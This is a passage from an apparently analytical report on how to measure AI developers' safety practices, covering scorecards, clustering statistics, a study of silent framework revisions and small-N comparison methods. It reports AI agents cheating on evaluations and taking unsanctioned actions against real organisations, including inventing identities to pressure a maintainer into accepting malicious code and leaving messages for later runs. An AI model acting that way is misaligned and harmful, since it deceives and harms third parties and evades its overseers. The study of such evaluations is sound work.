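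The July and September signatories probably differed in more than when they signed. The July commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier, and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, which belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. For the September group, which included software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. So the July group was mostly leading developers, which had more dangerous models to test and more reason to publish the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July firms' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also consider whether those firms had more time to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months.

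This is a selection problem, because whatever led a firm to sign early may also have led it to score well. A researcher can try to remove it by comparing firms that are alike in other ways, but these data show that the result can be badly misleading. The July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, so a comparison among non-members includes only one early signatory. Inflection met 11 indicators, fewer than the September average, and the early signatories' advantage of 26 points becomes a disadvantage of six.

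One firm is very little evidence, and it isn't clear that Forum membership should be held constant. Four of the companies founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month as the commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has since published technical reports meant partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. If signing early encouraged firms to join, and joining helped them comply, then comparing only firms with the same membership status would remove part of the effect of signing early.

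The scoring also favours members slightly, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for one indicator, on forums that share information about risks, largely for belonging to the Forum. Dropping that indicator doesn't change the order. The lowest-scoring member would have 19 of the remaining 29 points, and IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, would have 16.

Scoring the same 30 indicators from documents that were public in June 2023, before anyone signed, could separate the two parts of the gap. If the July firms already led by 26 points, signing early would look much less important. Records of companies that the White House approached but that refused to sign would help show whether signing matters at all, although their reasons for refusing could also affect their scores.

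If the White House had randomly chosen which seven of the 15 companies to approach first, the same scores from the same few firms would have been strong evidence that signing early raised the scores.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader and relies more on judgment. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports, and a 35-question survey.

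Seven outside experts then graded each company by domain using letter grades, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A+ is worth 4.3.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Answered the survey |
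|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | no |

OpenAI's grade depends on where one looks, since the Institute's table has a C and its discussion of the results a C+.

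Compared with the December 2025 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Small changes in score can alter ranks at this end of the table, since only 0.23 points separate fifth place from seventh and one full letter grade in a single domain moves the overall score by 0.17. Part of the change may also come from what the index now covers. Since December, the Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. xAI failed that domain, where reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors.

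The survey is another possible reason. xAI skipped it for the first time since the index began, and the five companies that answered have the top five scores. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. The pattern has at least three possible explanations, and only the first involves a difference in safety. Companies with better practices have more to report, so they may be more willing to answer. Answering also gives the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, such as unpublished whistleblowing policies. And taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

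### Practice, disclosure or the graders' priorities

Suppose one firm follows 18 of 30 practices and documents all of them, while another follows 24 and documents half. A scorecard based on public documents gives the first firm 18 points and the second 12. The second firm could double its score to 24 by publishing what it already does, without becoming any safer.

The Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are true. For that reason it doesn't grade the protection of model weights, on which companies rarely publish anything. Wang and colleagues scored this lack of information as zero. Neither choice is wrong, but a company that protects its weights well and publishes nothing about it loses points only under Wang and colleagues' method.

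The index's current harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes, because it includes benchmark tests of the models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C− in this domain, above Meta's D−, although Meta beats both in every other domain except existential safety, where all three fail. Chinese companies with few published policies can evidently have models that do fairly well in tests. But the domain also covers incidents and privacy, so its grades don't measure model behaviour alone.

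Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs its own tests on models acting as agents, so its results don't depend on what companies disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a higher score in 62.8 percent of tests for that behaviour, against 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. A single grade for Google would hide both results. The tests don't show which of a company's practices produced the behaviour.

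A company's score depends on the choice of questions as much as on the evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. Two of the researchers had also worked on the White House study. IBM, which had met barely half of the White House indicators, came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. The five Forum members that the index covers all ranked in the middle, so the Forum's lead in the White House study doesn't extend to transparency in general. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to stand out.

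Scores also reflect the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information.

Stelling and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by judging only the text of safety frameworks. An earlier edition of their ratings used all public documents, which could favour large companies that publish a lot. In the new edition, they scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8.

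A high score therefore means that a company has promised a lot in precise terms. The promises may be badly designed, for example with a danger threshold set too high to catch anything, and the company may not keep them. Stelling and colleagues note that firms outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Perhaps the leaders could learn from these firms, or perhaps firms with less capable models can publish ambitious rules more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

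The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Stelling and colleagues weight four equally: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Without governance, OpenAI would average 33 percent and overtake Anthropic at 29 percent, while G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Governance may well deserve a quarter of the total, but nobody has the incident data to derive that share. G42's position calls for extra caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the ratings, helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.

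Critics of the Institute's index say its results reflect the graders' priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company can reject that position and still test its models thoroughly. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The index does include an indicator on preventing users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is hard to do if anyone can download the model's weights. Whether readers consider that a bias or a fair measure of risk depends on how dangerous they think open models are.

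For its safety frameworks domain, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its own reviewers did only the grading. The two assessments' similar rankings of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI therefore partly reflect the same evidence, and are less reassuring than agreement between independent scorecards would be.

### Scorecards as tools of accountability

Even if scorecards can't identify the practices that reduce harm, they can establish that a company has made a promise, or that it has published no evidence of keeping one. Wang and colleagues, for instance, rejected Salesforce's claim to have met the commitment on rewards for reporting flaws, because the company hadn't specified that its programme covered AI systems. That finding concerns a single firm and needs no comparison group.

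Scorecards also show what is feasible. A framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. If a company calls a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it, the company has to explain the difference. Stelling and colleagues published the score, the supporting quotation and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company or a regulator can dispute any score more easily than it could dispute the Institute's confidential grades.

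Some evidence suggests that companies respond to scorecards. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that had also appeared in the first edition published something new. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he is not a neutral source.

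The improvement in transparency didn't last. By 2025 the average was back down to about 40, and Meta's score had fallen by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain things.

A scorecard becomes less useful as data on companies' behaviour when it changes that behaviour. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A later study that used framework scores to predict incidents would then partly be comparing how much companies want good scores. Independent audits of companies' practices and penalties for broken promises would both help. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it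 is unclear what counts as a violation. A framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" is hard to violate, so scoring the wording at least shows regulators which promises they could enforce.

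## Counting models, test runs and commitments instead of firms

One developer can supply many observations. It releases several models a year and has a safety framework with dozens of commitments, and an evaluator can run each model through the same test hundreds of times. Counting these instead of firms increases the sample from eight to hundreds or thousands.

For most questions about safety practices, counting models, test runs or commitments instead of firms adds much less information than the larger count suggests, because observations from the same firm tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. Two models from one company usually share much of their training data and many of their engineers, so a researcher learns less about the industry by testing both than by testing models from two companies.

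### What 800 observations from eight firms are worth

Take n firms with m observations each. Let ρ be the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between firms, which is also the correlation between two observations from the same firm. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which firm an observation comes from. If ρ is 1, all of a firm's observations are identical. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate the average equally well:

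nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With eight firms, 100 observations from each and a within-firm correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the 800 observations are equivalent to 800 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 26, independent ones.

To derive the formula, split each outcome into a part that is common to all of a firm's observations, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging a firm's m observations divides the individual variance by m but leaves the common variance as it was. The average over n firms therefore has variance

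σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / n.

The variance would be σ²/N for N independent observations, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m approaches zero and the effective sample size approaches n/ρ. With eight firms and a ρ of 0.3, that limit is 26.7, and 100 observations per firm already reach 98 percent of it.

| Observations from each of eight firms | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
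|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 55 | 22 | 11 |
| 100 | 134 | 26 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 157 | 27 | 11 |
| No limit | 160 | 27 | 11 |

Even 26 is too high for a study that compares firms with and without a practice, because the researcher still has to estimate the variation between firms from only eight firms. In the earlier example of four adopters and four non-adopters, the true difference had to be about 2.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 100 observations per firm and a ρ of 0.3, the required difference falls to 1.3 standard deviations of the individual observations, and it stays at 1.3 however many more observations per firm the researcher collects.

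A researcher who ignores clustering will get a standard error that is too small. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the true variance of an estimate can exceed the reported one by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per firm and ρ is the correlation between errors within a firm. Economists call this the Moulton factor. It grows with m, so the problem is worst in the large datasets that look most impressive. With 10,000 transcripts per firm, a ρ of only 0.01 makes the true standard error about ten times the reported one.

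After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that three of its models had breached three outside organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). The runs are good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about the average developer, because they all come from one firm. With a within-firm correlation (ρ) of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about three independent observations of the average developer.

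### Tracing 710 commitments

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted commitments instead of companies. When a developer revises its safety framework, it usually publishes a changelog, blog post or other account of what it changed. Zhu measured how many of the changes a reader could learn about from that account alone.

Zhu collected every retrievable version of the twelve published frameworks. Seven developers had issued at least two versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions commitment by commitment. A commitment is any statement of what the company already does, will do, may do or intends to do. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. The pairs contain 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the later version.

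Four of the pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. In the other eight, Zhu found 392 material changes. For 140 of them, a reader of the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 134, the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change. The account gave no indication of the remaining 118, or 30 percent. In total, the developers failed to fully identify 64 percent of the changes.

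Some of these changes matter a good deal. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause scaling if it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. In the next version, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and it did not mention the difference in the changelog. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not include this among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress running at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced that with acceleration "from historical rates", but described the definitions as sharper in its announcement.

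Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 percent, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, but the share is still 70 percent without those mixed cases. The share is between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out.

Researchers partly choose their number of observations. If a researcher splits one commitment into three, an unannounced change to it counts three times. Zhu repeated the analysis by document section, which reduced the number of observations from 392 changes to 170 sections. Zhu counted a section as identified if the developer had fully announced at least one change in it. By this measure, developers failed to identify 49 percent of the sections.

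### Eight pairs or 392 changes

Zhu also compared two ways of explaining a revision. Three of the eight accounts were narratives, meaning prose such as an announcement post, and five were itemised changelogs. Companies that wrote narratives did not fully identify 70 percent of changes, compared with 61 percent for those that published changelogs. A company chooses one form of account for a whole revision, so the comparison has eight units. Zhu therefore used a permutation test, which assigned the narrative label to each of the 56 possible sets of three accounts and gave a p-value of 0.13. A test that treats all the changes as independent gives 0.10.

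The two p-values differ more than they appear to, because the 0.10 is two-sided and the 0.13 is one-sided. Zhu's figures for the individual pairs show that seven of the 56 assignments produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap with narratives doing worse, and another six produce one in the opposite direction. The two-sided p-value from the permutation test is therefore 13/56, or 0.23.

Clustering within pairs is fairly mild in these data. The variance of the rates across the eight pairs is about 1.9 times what it would be if every change were an independent draw, so the 392 changes are worth roughly 200 independent ones. That's still plenty for estimating the overall rate. Zhu gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69 percent, and allowing for the clustering widens it only to about 58 to 71. But more commitments per framework would add almost nothing to the comparison of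 narratives with lists.

The same data support a firmer answer to a different question, which is whether companies are quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They failed to fully identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Each revision contains both kinds of change, so each pair allows a comparison between changes that the same company described in the same account. Weakenings were less visible in seven of the eight pairs. If either kind were equally likely to be the less visible one, the probability of seven or more out of eight would be 9/256, or 0.035, and a two-sided test would give 0.07.

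Some of those eight comparisons rest on few cases, with only two strengthenings in OpenAI's revision and four in Anthropic's largest. The gap also nearly disappears if a partial mention counts as identification. Companies mention the type of commitment about equally often whether they strengthen or weaken it, but they are more likely to spell out the change when it makes them look stricter.

Zhu also split the pairs at January 1, 2026, when California's SB 53 began to require large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The share of changes that developers failed to identify fully was 0.60 in the three pairs completed before that date and 0.67 in the five completed after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few pairs, and the groups are also hard to compare because they contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after the law took effect,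 and OpenAI only before. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic rose from 0.56 to 0.67 and Google DeepMind fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Neither group's share includes xAI's June 2026 revision, because xAI published no account of its changes from which to calculate a rate.

### Who did the counting

Zhu used language models for much of the work of coding the 710 commitments. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu reviewed 244 of the rows individually, and the model then repeated the whole task three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the existing codes. No other person coded the data independently.

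These decisions affected the results. Under the earlier codes, the companies' accounts did not indicate 53 percent of the changes at all, instead of 30 percent, and the permutation test comparing narratives with lists gave 0.071 instead of 0.13. The 64 percent figure changed less, from 67 percent.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether the company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement with Zhu on that question was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

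Coders can be clustered too. Three runs of one model probably repeat many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among three people working independently. All the models used as coders here also come from Anthropic, whose two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that their coding favoured the company, but a model from another developer would provide a better check, and independent human coders would provide a better one still.

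### 122 runs of one challenge

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

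| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The p-value depends on whether one counts actions or runs. If the 19 actions were independent, a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would have a p-value of about 0.002, given the number of runs for each model. But AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If one counts runs instead, the comparison is nine of 43 for one model against one of 35 for the other, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.02.

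Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Because of this interference between runs, one early misbehaving run can produce several more. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. A fair comparison of the models would need those runs spread evenly among them.

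With separate runs and correct prompts, a test like this can establish that Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, but not which company practice made them differ. The companies use different training data, methods of training against bad behaviour and internal reviews before release. Any of these could explain the gap, as could a difference in capability or persistence. A million runs of each model would measure the gap almost perfectly but wouldn't separate these explanations, because every run of Mythos 5 reflects all of Anthropic's practices and every run of GPT-5.6 Sol reflects all of OpenAI's. AISI had also disabled the classifiers, so the results provide no evidence on whether classifiers work.

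Another set of AISI tests has more models and far more runs. In its hacking tasks, AISI looked for cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the GPT-5.4 count as 67 runs. Converting the other percentages to counts gives totals of 181 attempts in 1,425 runs for OpenAI's models and 80 in 950 for Anthropic's.

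| Unit | Comparison | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | 1,425 against 950 | below 0.001 |
| Model | 3 against 2 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Firm | 1 against 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

All three p-values come from the same data. The lowest is the right one for testing whether these three OpenAI models cheat more on these tasks than these two Anthropic models, provided that the runs are independent. A prediction about whether the next OpenAI model will cheat more than the next Anthropic model has to be based on five models, and the p-value of 0.1 is the smallest possible when comparing three models with two. An estimate of the effect of a practice that one company has and the other lacks would rest on two observations, one for each company.

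The spread between the five models is small compared with the variation between runs. It implies a ρ of roughly 0.005, although five models are too few to estimate it precisely. With 475 runs per model, even a ρ that small makes the 2,375 runs equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that more capable models did not cheat more, so AISI thinks the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, have a substantial influence. That is plausible, but "the details of training" covers everything the companies do differently in training. The measurements are also uneven, because AISI used a language model as a monitor to detect cheating from each agent's reasoning and actions, but did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If the monitor misses more cheating when it sees less reasoning,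 those two models cheated more often than reported.

Results also vary with the test. On METR's tasks, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR believes observed rates depend on more than a model's tendencies, so it is risky to attribute a difference in rates to anything a developer did.

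### When the practice varies inside a firm

More observations per firm do help when the practice varies within the firm. Suppose each of the eight firms monitors 50 of its 100 agents, and the two halves are otherwise alike. Anything peculiar to a firm affects both halves equally, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one half's average from the other's. Only the individual part of the variance, (1 − ρ)σ², remains. At a ρ of 0.3, the 800 observations give as much information as 800/0.7, or about 1,140, independent ones. The smallest effect the study can detect with 80 percent power falls from 1.3 standard deviations to about 0.17.

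That calculation assumes that monitoring has the same effect at every firm. If it works at some firms and not at others, the study can still estimate the average effect for these eight firms, but the number of firms again limits any conclusion about developers in general. A study with data from only one firm can estimate the effect only at that firm.

An evaluator could extend AISI's July test, which disabled the classifiers, by running Mythos 5 on the same challenge with the classifiers on and with them off. The classifiers would be the only systematic difference between the two sets of runs. If unsanctioned actions occur in 21 percent of runs without classifiers, as they did in July, it would take about 190 runs of each kind to detect a halving of that rate. That is more than AISI ran in July but far easier than finding more developers. To keep the runs independent, the evaluator would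 have to prevent agents from leaving files for each other. Even if Anthropic's classifiers worked, OpenAI's might not.

Two companies in Zhu's data used both a narrative and a list, which allows a natural version of this comparison. The table shows the share of material changes that each company failed to identify fully.

| Company | With an itemised list | With a narrative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
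| Anthropic | 55.7% | 67.4% | 11.7 points |
| Google DeepMind | 48.1% | 75.0% | 26.9 points |

A lasting trait of the company, such as a general habit of saying little, can't explain either difference. An industry-wide trend can't easily explain both, since Anthropic published its list before its narrative and DeepMind did the reverse. But there are only two companies, and the revisions differed in content. DeepMind didn't fully identify any of its weakenings under either form. Its rate was lower with a list partly because that revision weakened only six commitments, against 17 in the earlier one. Each company chose the form of each account knowing what it had changed, so the selection problem is now within firms instead of between them.

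One of Anthropic's revisions comes closer to holding everything but the format constant. When it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, the company published two short written accounts and a redline, which is a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Zhu found five material changes. The redline marked all of them, but someone who read only the written accounts would have missed two, at least in part. Both formats covered the same revision and had the same authors, so little besides the format can explain the difference. But Anthropic might have written fuller accounts if it had not also published a redline, and a redline includes every change by construction. A redline also leaves readers to work out which edits matter.

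The sample size is the number of units that could each have had the practice or not, independently of the others. When an evaluator can switch a classifier on or off for each run, each run is a unit. If a company has outsiders test some of its models before release, the unit is the model, and thousands of runs on four models still make a sample of four. The company may also send its most dangerous models for testing, which would make testing look harmful even when comparing models within one firm. Choosing the models by lottery would prevent that.

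The same applies to time. If a developer starts monitoring its agents in June, a million transcripts from before and a million from after come from only two periods. A new model or a change of staff in June would affect the comparison as much as the monitoring would.

Some practices, such as a whistleblower policy or the structure of the board, are the same across a whole firm at any given moment. Economists often give each firm its own baseline in a regression, which removes anything constant about the firm, including practices like these. The researcher can then only compare a dozen companies or wait for one of them to change its practice.

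## Comparing similar cases

Historians and political scientists often have only a handful of countries to compare, and they try to choose ones that leave few rival explanations. A researcher with a dozen developers can do the same by looking for two or three firms whose similarities and differences point to a single cause, instead of putting every firm into one statistical test.

### Mill's methods

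John Stuart Mill described two ways of doing this in *A System of Logic* (1843).

The method of agreement compares cases that have the same outcome and only one other thing in common. Suppose two developers each have a serious incident. One is a large American company that keeps its model weights secret, and the other is a small French company that publishes them. They also have different products, investors and regulators, but both let their agents use the internet without restriction. By the method of agreement, unrestricted internet access caused the incidents.

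The method of difference compares cases that have different outcomes but are alike in everything except one factor. Suppose two large American developers both let their agents use the internet freely and differ only in that one has staff watching the agents live. If only the firm without live monitoring has an incident, a researcher using this method would conclude that the lack of monitoring caused it.

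Mill himself didn't think the methods would work in politics. His example was the effect of trade restrictions on national wealth. To apply the method of difference, a researcher would need two countries that were identical except for their trade laws, and no such countries exist.

Political scientists usually settle for a most-similar-cases design, in which the cases only have to match on factors that could plausibly affect the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI look like a good pair. Both are large American developers, both signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues found that they met 24 and 25 of the 30 indicators. Suppose only one of them had staff watching its agents live, and that company had fewer incidents. The factors they share couldn't explain the gap, but other differences could, such as how many agents they run or how they train them. If no single firm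 is similar enough, a researcher can use a weighted average of several firms as the comparison, which economists call a synthetic control.

### Lieberson's objection

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticized this kind of reasoning in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991). He argued that Mill's methods work only if causes are deterministic (a cause always produces its effect), causes don't interact, and the researcher hasn't left any out. He used car accidents as one example. If a drunk driver and a sober driver both crash, the method of agreement rules out alcohol as a cause, because only one of them had been drinking.

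Safety practices also don't fully determine whether a firm has an incident. Suppose live monitoring cuts a firm's chance of a serious incident in a given year from 40 to 20 percent. A researcher compares two firms that are identical except that only one uses live monitoring.

| Result for the pair | Probability | Conclusion by Mill's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the firm without monitoring has an incident | 32% | Monitoring prevents incidents |
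| Only the firm with monitoring has an incident | 12% | Monitoring causes incidents |
| Both have one, or neither does | 56% | Monitoring makes no difference |

Even with a perfectly matched pair and a practice that halves the risk, the researcher gets the right answer less than a third of the time.

Interaction means that the effect of one practice depends on another. Monitoring may help only if the people watching the agents have the authority to shut them down. If so, two firms whose staff lack that authority will have similar records even if only one of them monitors, and a researcher who compared only those two would conclude that monitoring is useless everywhere.

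Omitting a cause can mislead the researcher just as badly. The American and French developers might both have hired the same contractor to set up their test networks. A researcher who used the method of agreement without recording contractors would attribute the effects of the contractor's mistakes to internet access.

Defenders of case studies mostly accept that two cases can't prove a cause, and make weaker claims for the methods. James Mahoney (2000), in *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis*, treats the methods as ways to eliminate explanations. A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it, so one counterexample refutes either claim. For example, a single firm that has a serious incident despite live monitoring is enough to show that live monitoring isn't sufficient to prevent serious incidents.

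Regulators want to know whether monitoring makes incidents less likely, and one incident at a firm that monitors is very weak evidence about that. It does show that monitoring doesn't always prevent incidents, but hardly anyone claims that it does.

Alexander George and Andrew Bennett (2005), in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, recommend combining comparisons with evidence from inside each case. If a company's logs show that a monitor raised an alarm and an engineer then stopped the agent, the researcher has evidence that monitoring made a difference, and that evidence doesn't depend on how well two firms match. I find this a better answer to Lieberson, but it leaves the comparison a smaller role, mainly suggesting which firms to investigate.

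### Combinations of practices

Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis, or QCA, in *The Comparative Method* (1987), partly to deal with interaction. It looks for combinations of conditions instead of single causes. The researcher codes each practice as present or absent and lists every possible combination in a truth table, with one row per combination. Twelve invented firms and three practices give this one:

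| Outside testing | Live monitoring | Isolated test network | Firms | Avoided serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | no | no | 2 | no |
| no | yes | no | 1 | no |
| no | no | no | 2 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0 | unknown |

The researcher then simplifies the table. Firms with both testing and monitoring avoided incidents with or without an isolated network, so isolation drops out of that combination. Firms with both monitoring and isolation avoided incidents with or without testing, so testing drops out. The result is

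no serious incident = (testing AND monitoring) OR (monitoring AND isolation).

Among these firms, monitoring is necessary for avoiding incidents, because no firm avoided them without it. It isn't sufficient, because one firm with only monitoring still had an incident. Each of the two combinations is sufficient.

No firm has only an isolated network, so that row is empty. If such a firm existed and had avoided incidents, monitoring would no longer count as necessary for avoiding them. The researcher has to leave the row open or guess the outcome.

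The number of empty rows grows quickly as practices are added. With k yes-or-no practices there are 2ᵏ combinations, so five practices give 32 rows. Twelve firms can fill at most 12 of them, which leaves at least 20 empty. Twenty unknown yes-or-no outcomes can be filled in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. If firms adopted each practice by coin flip, they would occupy about ten rows on average. Real developers adopt practices in bundles, so they would occupy fewer.

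A sparse table can also be free of contradictions by chance. A contradiction arises when two firms in the same row have different outcomes, and researchers often take a lack of contradictions as a sign that they have found the right conditions. Suppose coin flips decide both the practices and the outcomes of twelve firms, so the practices have no effect on the outcomes. With five practices, the table will have no contradictions about 36 percent of the time, because few firms share a row. With three practices, the figure is about 2.5 percent. A researcher with twelve developers should therefore choose at most three practices, before looking at the outcomes.

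Ragin later relaxed the requirement that every firm in a row has the same outcome. Researchers can now calculate a row's consistency, the share of its firms that have the outcome, and accept rows above a threshold such as 80 percent. This answers Lieberson's point about deterministic causes if rows contain many firms, but a row with one firm can only have a consistency of 0 or 100 percent.

### Choosing only firms that had incidents

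Investigators naturally start with the companies where something went wrong. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained the danger of choosing cases by their outcome in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Several scholars had studied fast-growing developing countries, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much wider set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship largely disappeared, because many governments had repressed unions without getting growth.

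Suppose that ten of twelve developers hire outside evaluators, four of the twelve have serious incidents, and all four are among the ten. Someone who studies only those four will find that every one of them hired outside evaluators. But if incidents had nothing to do with hiring evaluators, the chance of that pattern would still be

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) = 0.42.

The pattern is unremarkable, and the researcher can discover this only by counting the firms without incidents.

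Selecting on the outcome is reasonable for one purpose, testing whether a condition is necessary. If one firm had the outcome without the condition, the condition isn't necessary, and firms without the outcome are irrelevant to that question. A condition that passes this test may still be trivial if every firm meets it, as with having electricity.

### Four companies and one evaluator

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests set up by the same security firm, Irregular, which developers hire to test models before release. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The networks should have been isolated, but they were connected to the internet.

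This looks like an unusually good opportunity for a most-similar-cases comparison, because four leading developers met the same problem at the same evaluator.

| Company | Date of the tests | How the company found out | When it went public | Number of runs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
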